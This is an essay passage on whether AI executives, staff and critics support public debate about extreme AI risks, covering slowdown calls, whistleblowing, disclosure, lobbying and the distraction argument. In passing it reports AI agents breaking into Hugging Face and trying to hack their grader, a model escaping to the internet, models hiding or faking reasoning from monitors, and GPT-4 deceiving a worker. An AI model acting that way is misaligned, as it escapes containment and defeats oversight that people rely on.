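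Pachocki wanted to alert the public, but his requests are addressed to companies and governments. In a post also called *An Alien Mind*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises him as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it needs to, but that it can't solve the problem alone, so the world needs international coordination to enforce formal safety standards.

On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Critics saw the company as boasting about the thing its chief scientist feared, but a public debate about automated AI research needs figures like this one, whatever the motive for publishing them.

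Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, appealed to the public more directly. He resigned from Anthropic in early September, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026) reports that he believes the race between companies is putting humanity at risk. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026).

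Coxon gave up his shares about ten weeks before Anthropic went public in the largest share offering on record. This is good evidence that he meant what he said, but people who resign over safety are probably not typical of those who stay.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month he wrote on X that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. These public posts informed people outside the company, but Hubinger did not ask the public to do anything, and he was just as likely to be addressing colleagues and rival companies.

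Anthropic seems to have tolerated a senior scientist agreeing in public with someone who had just resigned in protest. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) still described the scientist as the company's alignment lead in late November.

### What Amodei wants from the public

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the weekend after Coxon's interviews. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole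 internet.

He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise stop them.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

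All three are requests to companies or governments. Amodei mentions the public in only one sentence of the argument, writing that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slower progress would allow more time for the necessary public deliberations.

That sentence supports both the debate claim and a version of the participation claim, and it matters more because the head of a frontier company wrote it. But a say in how people use AI comes after the decisions about what to build, much like the say that researchers in the UCL survey favoured. Amodei also presents deliberation as a welcome side effect of slowing down, which he wants mainly so that specialists have time to make the systems safe.

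Amodei's other essays help to explain this order of priorities. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If politics is that slow, the public has little hope of influencing AI unless development slows down. But someone could also use the comparison to argue for leaving the decisions to people who can act quickly.

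In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks for a careful discussion of AI's risks that avoids "doomerism", by which he means treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way. He complains that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that their language and extreme demands made a backlash inevitable.

He may be right about the backlash, but someone who wants a careful debate can easily end up wanting fewer people in it. A debate among the whole public will include frightened people, religious people and people who exaggerate, and the head of a company that builds the technology is badly placed to judge which of them are sensible.

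At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went into more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He suggests that AI legislation should cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. None of his five principles for legislation provides for consulting the public. But he says that publishing detailed analyses of the risks improves society's oversight, and he wants US states to stay free to pass stricter laws than the federal government does, which would leave voters with more ways to influence the rules.

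Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published an essay on the same day. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, they argued that AI must preserve people's freedom and humanity's control over its own future, and proposed evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become. Somebody would have to set those limits, and "humanity's control" could mean control by voters or by a few companies and officials.

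Dave Karpf put this problem to Amodei in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He thinks people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. His objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere executive can still propose a plan that leaves executives with most of the control.

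Still, Amodei and Pachocki could have made their requests privately to the people they wanted to persuade. Instead, they published them in essays, where Karpf and anyone else could dispute them.

### Whether staff are free to speak

A public debate about frontier AI depends on whether people who have seen the systems can talk about them. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to disparage the company. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that the clause embarrassed him and that he hadn't known about it. The company then released most former staff from the promise.

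The threat could deter people from speaking publicly even if OpenAI never carried it out. Someone with most of their savings in OpenAI shares would have thought hard before giving an interview. The silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied with what they had seen.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included a promise not to disparage the company in some of its past agreements. It acknowledged this in July 2024 and said it wouldn't enforce those agreements against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

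In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks but have little obligation to share it, and that staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They said ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because these mostly protect people who report crimes, and building a dangerous AI system may be legal.

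The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that stop people criticising the company over risks
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may take concerns about risks to the public as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

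This letter comes closer to the debate claim than any of the four joint statements. Its signatories asked for conditions that would let people who knew about the risks tell the public about them, but they didn't ask for the public to decide anything.

Only thirteen people signed, and six of them withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he had nothing to warn about at the time, but signed because he thought the right to warn would matter as AI became more powerful. A researcher who thinks the current risks are small could agree with him.

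OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial. This is about as clear as a company's stated support for debate gets, though it came only weeks after OpenAI dropped an agreement that had discouraged former staff from taking part in one.

The law has since given staff some protection. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers, and requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. But it protects only reports to the authorities or to people inside the company who can investigate. It would not protect an engineer who took the same concern to a newspaper. The law is consistent with taking the risks seriously, but it falls well short of what the letter's signatories wanted.

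### What companies disclose

In August 2026, a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the evaluation non-profit METR published an investigation of it. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and linked to his company's account of them. He urged every frontier company to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

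Disclosing the Hugging Face incident may not have taken much courage, because the victim was another company that could have made it public itself. OpenAI's disclosure of a later incident is therefore more impressive. Lotz reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

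Anthropic also invited outside researchers from METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR then reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI explained much of the speedup. This finding is valuable to anyone who wants to debate automated AI research, and outsiders could not have worked it out for themselves.

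But companies still decide most of what the public learns. A company that publishes two of its ten incidents will look more open than one that has a single incident and doesn't publish it. SB 53 limits this discretion by requiring frontier developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, but the reports are confidential and the public gets only anonymised summaries.

Amodei's embedded evaluators could leave the same gap. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, partly because a frank report could start a run on the bank. Evaluators with the same duties could make AI companies safer without telling the public much. Whether they help public debate depends on what they are allowed to publish.

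Some information comes out through leaks. Mowshowitz writes that *An Alien Mind* appeared after a leak about design changes to OpenAI's models briefly made them look even harder to monitor than they were. In his view, Pachocki hurried to prevent misunderstandings that could have encouraged other companies to neglect monitoring. If he is right, the essay was partly a response to the release of information OpenAI hadn't chosen to reveal, though it reads like a spontaneous warning.

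Companies have good reasons to keep some secrets. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A full account of how an agent broke out of a test could also help someone repeat it. The August 2026 risk report that Amodei links to in his essay is redacted, and some redaction is reasonable in a document about how a system might help people build weapons.

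Security is a weaker reason for withholding other information. Thieves and terrorists would gain little from learning how likely a company's scientists think a catastrophe is, how many incidents the company has had, or how much of its research AI now does. Citizens would need to know all three to have a serious debate.

### Discussions behind closed doors

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They expected the public and politicians to turn against them, and assumed Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down.

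Planning for disasters is normal, and an AI company would be irresponsible not to do it. OpenAI told Curi that it runs exercises on many scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The danger wasn't a secret either. Many insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, the period Amodei had mentioned in his essay a month earlier. But the executives kept their political planning to themselves. Curi reports that it focused mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives knew that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe.

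This looks like a preference for settling the policy with legislators before the public gets angry. That has some merit, since laws passed in a panic are often bad. But if executives expect a disaster within a year, the best time for a public debate is before it happens. Waiting would leave the public to respond to proposals that companies and legislators had already discussed without it.

More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Mills, for her November report, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In tests, these models had become difficult or impossible to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning or written out false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models, and some thought companies should stop training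 them.

Keeping such models inside the company could prevent misuse, but it would also make a public debate harder. In 2023 anyone could try ChatGPT and form an opinion about it. If the most capable systems stay internal, people outside will argue about systems they have never seen, using whatever information the companies choose to provide. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself.

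Some of these private discussions are about who should be in charge. Lotz describes an earlier Axios report that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Amodei disputed the report and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Even if only a few employees hold this view, few questions matter more to the rest of humanity, and the public learned about the argument from a journalist.

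Both original reports rely on sources Axios doesn't name. Two dozen is a lot for a news story, but the two companies have many thousands of employees, and those who talk to reporters may be unusually worried. The reports are good evidence that these discussions happened, but much weaker evidence of how many staff took each side.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who sponsored a state AI safety law, accuses AI companies of saying one thing about regulation in public and lobbying for another. The charge fits some companies much better than others because their positions differ so much.

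OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a government agency should license the most powerful AI models. In August 2024, however, OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

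A company that supports regulation can still prefer national rules to state ones, since fifty different laws would be a nuisance. But asking for national rules instead of state ones becomes a way to avoid regulation when a national law is unlikely. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI regulation without passing federal rules to replace it.

Anthropic took a different side. It asked for changes that narrowed SB 1047 and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to block state laws, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. In his November essay, Amodei repeats that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every AI law.

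The same split appeared in campaign spending for the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules over state laws, launched in August 2025. Its backers, including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had committed more than $100 million. The fund chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Meta set up its own funds to back friendly candidates in state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

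| Donor | Recipient | What the recipient favours |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and others | Leading the Future | Light national rules in place of state AI laws |
| Meta | Its own political funds | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | Candidates who want stronger AI safeguards |

Brockman is the best example in support of Bores's charge. He helped fund a campaign against one of the country's best-known supporters of AI safety laws, and in November 2026 he co-wrote an essay calling for limits on superintelligence. He gave his own money, not OpenAI's. He could have changed his mind during a year in which his company's agents broke into another company, or he may think strict limits are acceptable only if the federal government sets them.

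Leading the Future's early advertising against Bores attacked his past work for the software company Palantir rather than his AI law. Voters who saw it could have decided he was a bad candidate without learning that AI regulation was the reason for the campaign. Ads against the law would at least have told them that there was a debate about it.

### Competition and Anthropic's delay

When critics ask why companies don't slow down, the companies cite competition. Amodei adds that a company that fell behind would be less able to improve the rest of the industry by example. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually take more interest in those practices.

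Competition is a good reason for a company not to pause alone, and a fair one for keeping its research methods secret. But it doesn't explain why a company would spend money to defeat a law that would also bind its rivals.

Anthropic did slow down a little on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety-related work. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model in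 research on more capable ones.

Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to see the delay as a serious sacrifice. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news could have moved the price of a company that had been trading for less than two weeks. Moving 100 skilled people off the work that gives Anthropic its lead may set the company back more than the six weeks.

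Mowshowitz, who supports most of Amodei's proposals, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, which seems a fair assessment.

Anthropic decided on the delay alone, told the public afterwards, and plans to use the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. Two weeks between training a model and using it for research allows for more tests, but is far too short for outsiders to discuss whether the company should go ahead. OpenAI's pause in September had similar limits.

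### Staff and their employers

Most employees have no say in what their company lobbies for or which candidates its president supports, so a company's conduct is poor evidence of what its staff think. The clearest example is from September 2024, when more than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, publicly asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, even though some of their own employers had lobbied against it.

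Staff who know about the unreleased models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and employees at several frontier companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Executives would presumably disagree, and Amodei's and Pachocki's essays are hardly complacent. But these complaints suggest that a company's stated position is a poor guide to what its researchers believe.

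Staff are not all more worried or more open than their employers, either. At Anthropic, Amodei has said publicly that society must have a say and that people should keep their free will, while Axios reports that some of his employees are comfortable handing authority to machines. The staff who speak up mostly want somebody to slow down or take more care. Apart from the signatories of the 2024 letter on the right to warn, few have made the public's access to information their main demand.

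Most employees have said nothing in public. Some are probably content with how their company behaves. Others have signed confidentiality agreements, hold shares that could lose value in a scandal, or think they can do more good by staying quiet and working on safety. Anyone who withheld their name even from *Pacing the Frontier* is unlikely to express a more critical opinion in public.

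## Why do some researchers object to a debate centred on extreme risks?

When company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, several computer scientists replied that the public was having the wrong debate. Some critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Others think it is based on a misunderstanding of the technology, or that it mainly benefits the companies. Few of them want the public to stop debating AI, but some want much less of the debate to be about extinction.

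### Attention for present harms

The distraction argument starts from the fact that attention is scarce. A senator who spends an afternoon asking how machines might escape human control can't use that time to ask why faulty software cut off someone's benefits.

Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) raised an early objection in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published three days after the pause letter. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who used to work at Google, and Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. The four complained that the letter ignored harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts blame from companies to machines, and wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

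They argued for public participation more clearly than the letter they were criticising did. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists and migrants who face automated border controls. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders shouldn't make the big decisions, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money shouldn't either.

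By 2026 Gebru had a more developed alternative, which people could debate without mentioning superintelligence. In AI Now Institute's *Frugal AI*, a February interview, she argues for small tools that each do one job. As an example of what goes wrong otherwise, she cites Whisper, an OpenAI speech model that some doctors use to transcribe notes, which turned a remark about a necklace into a story about a man killing people with a knife. She says older speech software misheard words but didn't invent whole passages. She prefers the approach of Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which collects Māori speech with the help of Māori speakers and refused to license the data to an American company.

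Bender is more openly hostile to the debate about extinction. In late April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI. The following week, Bender and Alex Hanna, research director at Gebru's institute, mocked clips of it in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing. Bender recalled that one of the Senate's nine AI forums had been entirely about extreme risk, and Hanna regretted that people who warn of such risks were getting attention at all.

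But their own examples are weak evidence of distraction. Eight of the nine forums were on other subjects. Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal, praised a press conference on AI and jobs that Sanders had held with union leaders a few weeks earlier, so the senator's fear of extinction hadn't stopped him campaigning about work. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online forum post, argues that concern about one AI risk doesn't usually displace concern about others, and that people should presume claims of distraction are false until someone shows otherwise.

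### An experimental test

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, between February and June 2024. Two were in the United States, and the third was split equally between the United States and Britain.

The researchers assigned some participants to read five headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing similar across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they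 happened.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment to ask | Repeat in June 2024 |
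|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, which makes flukes likely, so they applied a statistical correction. After the correction, only the +0.18 increase was clearly different from zero. The one decrease, −0.42, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is the study's best evidence for distraction, but it disappeared when the researchers asked a larger group the same question a few weeks later.

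In every group of the June experiment, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about bias. But participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas Bender and Hanna are worried about years of coverage. Participants could also rate every harm highly, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. The experiments don't show how editors, legislators or funders divide their time and money, which is where distraction would do most damage.

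### Is AI a normal technology?

Other critics accept that people can worry about more than one kind of risk at once, but think the worry about extreme risks is mistaken. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, whether it saves humanity or destroys it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

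Their main argument is that AI can change the world only as fast as institutions adopt it, which would give people time to notice problems and fix them. A company can invent a better model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it must retrain staff, rewrite procedures and work out who is liable for mistakes. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell writes that buying more chips cannot speed up this process. The reviewer concludes that safety laws aimed at AGI would be premature, because legislators would be guessing at problems that may never take the form they expect.

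In September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much work it hands to AI, Narayanan applied the same reasoning to automated AI research. He pointed out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and deliver products only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any job that someone can specify clearly, leaving people with the essential but hard-to-describe work in between. He thinks this human bottleneck is good because it gives people chances to check what AI is doing.

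But Narayanan also thinks people could lose that control if AI improved itself in a closed loop without human involvement. He calls this a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. So one of the best-known sceptics of an intelligence explosion wants rules for the process that Amodei and Pachocki fear. He disagrees with them much more about how close the danger is than about whether it deserves attention.

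The AI Futures Project, which published a much more alarming forecast called *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It rejects the ideas that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can stay safe by controlling AI systems without making sure the systems have the right goals.

The forum post *AI is not normal technology* is more conciliatory. It grants that the essay is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but says the more important risks lie elsewhere, above all in biosecurity. This is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because slow adoption protects society only from harms that depend on adoption. A group that wants to make a virus needs one capable model and some laboratory skill, even if hospitals are slow to adopt the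 same model. Similarly, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them, before they had reached any customers.

Even someone who finds these dangers unlikely may have reason to discuss them. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to an editorial in *Nature*, applies the familiar risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. The principle is sound, but it doesn't determine how much of the debate an unlikely disaster should take up.

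Yann LeCun more flatly rejects the premise that advanced AI poses extreme risks. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both become prominent in warning of such risks. LeCun has argued since at least 2019 that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. He says evolution gave some animals this drive, but engineers don't need to build it into machines. The usual reply is that a system could seek power without any such drive, because power is useful for achieving most goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

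The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reported in October that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and still says he isn't worried. LeCun's view is an objection to the claim that the risks are serious, at least for extreme risks. Someone can hold this view and still welcome public debate, which LeCun has often joined.

### Starting from what already worries people

Some researchers would leave the question of extinction open and start the public debate with other issues. O'Donovan and colleagues advise policymakers and AI researchers to work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. They think the current debate alienates people and discourages them from taking part, and they want new forms of public dialogue.

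Some experimental evidence supports this. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect the end of the world to their own lives. Their objection is to tactics, since they want more public pressure on AI policy.

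But the public's worries can change, and both pieces of advice rest on research from before the incidents of 2026. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, describes a meeting in suburban New Jersey that September, where neighbours asked their representative in Congress about data centres, but also about "recursively self-improving" machines taking over the world. This is only one anecdote, but a dialogue that began with those people's concerns would have to include an extreme risk.

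### Warnings as advertising

The most cynical explanation for AI companies' warnings about extreme risks is that they help sell the product, because customers will assume that a system clever enough to threaten humanity can also handle business tasks such as accounting.

Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) gives the example of a well-known story in GPT-4's system card, a document in which OpenAI described the model's testing and failures. In the story, GPT-4 tricks a worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The card leaves out the prompts and other help that people gave the model, which makes the story much scarier. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and famous writers then repeat the stories for free. In May 2026, Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quoted a similar complaint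 from Bender about companies' "unsubstantiated claims of power".

The timing of the warnings made people more suspicious. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) questioned claims about self-improving AI two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Earlier that month, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru told Duran (2026) that companies had intensified their rhetoric because they wanted stock market listings and defence contracts. She hears a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they don't.

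Gebru added that companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to list their shares. If listing shares and delaying a listing both count as evidence of a marketing scheme, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against that claim. Anthropic went public two weeks after the interview appeared.

Alexander gives the fullest reply, pointing out that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. More than half gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance, and 72% wanted society to give safety research more priority. Some people have also risked money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he thought this could cost him $2 million in shares.

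Alexander also shows that some of the executives were worried before they had anything to advertise. Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017 he said on a podcast that he hoped rival AI organisations could cooperate on safety.

This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but people can profit from sincere beliefs. Amodei may have feared superintelligence for 13 years and also noticed that talking about it impresses investors. Marketing is a less plausible motive for the 1,386 company employees who have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though many of them also own shares.

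The advertising argument also doesn't show that the warnings are wrong, since a company can profit from a warning that is true. Anthropic may have a commercial interest in public alarm about AI, but LeCun's company has one in public calm. It is sensible to treat a company's claims about its own products with suspicion, whether they are frightening or reassuring, and to look for evidence from people who aren't selling anything.

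### Who writes the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics use the term for two different charges, which can't both be true of the same law.

One version of the objection is that large companies want strict rules because small rivals can't afford them. Suppose every developer of a powerful model had to pay $5 million for a safety audit. Anthropic could easily afford it, but the cost could shut down a ten-person start-up or a university project. In the other version, companies want weak rules that they can enforce on themselves. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said executives market their products as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation so that courts won't hold them liable under existing laws for systems that are merely faulty.

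In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, the computer scientist Ringer (2026) explains how frightening language could shift blame from AI companies to their systems. Saying that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face makes the agents sound like the culprits, even though OpenAI built them, chose the tests and was responsible for the confined environment that failed to hold them. Ringer compares this with a declaration by 27 winners of the Fields Medal, a top mathematics prize. Its title, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", sounds like a complaint about machines, but the text criticises the behaviour of AI companies.

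Ringer is right that companies should answer for what their systems do. But companies that fear losing control of those systems are still responsible for them. A zoo that lets a tiger escape is responsible because tigers are dangerous. Amodei supports keeping companies liable for carelessness, which is the opposite of what Gebru accuses executives of wanting. Her accusation better fits the companies that have lobbied against binding rules.

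In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) thinks that letting AI's builders decide how to govern it is a more immediate danger than the machines themselves. If so, the remedy is to involve more people in writing the rules. Fear of regulatory capture is therefore one of the better arguments for a wide public debate, including about extreme risks, because otherwise executives would settle the rules with a few officials.

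### Can the debate itself do harm?

A debate can make things worse if it frightens people without helping them act. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called fearmongering about existential risks unconstructive. Barrett complains that chief executives alarm the public by describing an existential threat as if it were someone else's job to prevent it.

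Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, takes the opposite view. She told Fortune (2026) in August that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk", although the only probability she would give was "not zero". If people at the companies believe catastrophe is a real possibility, keeping quiet to avoid alarm would mean deciding for everyone else that the risk is acceptable. Barrett's complaint is a good reason for executives to explain what they will do about the danger, but not for them to stop mentioning it.

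Fear could also lead to bad laws. At a DealBook panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in training frontier models. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). The strength of this objection depends on what the ban covers. Frontier training takes huge data centres, which inspectors could find without searching people's homes. As training becomes cheaper, though, enforcing a ban would mean watching many more people.

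Some supporters of pacing share the concern. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse. Hodak made his point on a public stage, and neither man was objecting to debate, which makes bad laws less likely to pass.

A third possible harm is the spread of dangerous technical detail, such as instructions for making a weapon or getting an agent past its safeguards. Citizens can debate whether companies should build such systems without seeing the instructions, so this is a reason to withhold particular documents, not to avoid the subject. Withholding detail becomes a problem when the detail is also evidence. Salvaggio notes that when METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help other companies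 develop similar techniques. The redaction may well be prudent, but it means the public has to take an important estimate partly on trust.

### Who wants less debate?

None of these critics asks the public to leave AI to the experts. Narayanan and Kapoor have publicly debated members of the AI Futures Project and written an essay with them. Gebru and her co-authors want to hear from more people than the companies do. Bender has a book and a podcast on the subject. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) ask people to talk about AI without describing it in human terms.

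Some critics want less debate about extreme risks in particular. *Nature*'s editors said so in a 2023 editorial that also called for serious discussion of "actual risks". Bender and Hanna clearly thought so in May 2026, and Gebru seems to agree, since she compares the spread of belief in machine gods to a zombie apocalypse. It would be wrong to count these three researchers as supporters of a public debate about the risks of advanced AI unless "risks" includes the harms of today's systems, because they think the most dramatic risks are imaginary.

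Published criticism is also poor evidence of how many researchers would prefer no public debate at all. Several of the writers who accuse companies of self-interest, including Barrett and Stoller, don't build or research AI. And a scientist who thinks specialists should handle the dangers quietly has little reason to publish that view.

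## On what do experts agree while they disagree about outcomes?

People who disagree widely about how likely a disaster is can still agree on a precaution if it takes little money or effort. A homeowner who thinks a fire is very unlikely and a neighbour who half expects one will both buy a smoke alarm, though only the neighbour might pay to replace the wiring. Experts who disagree about AI could support a public debate for the same reason.

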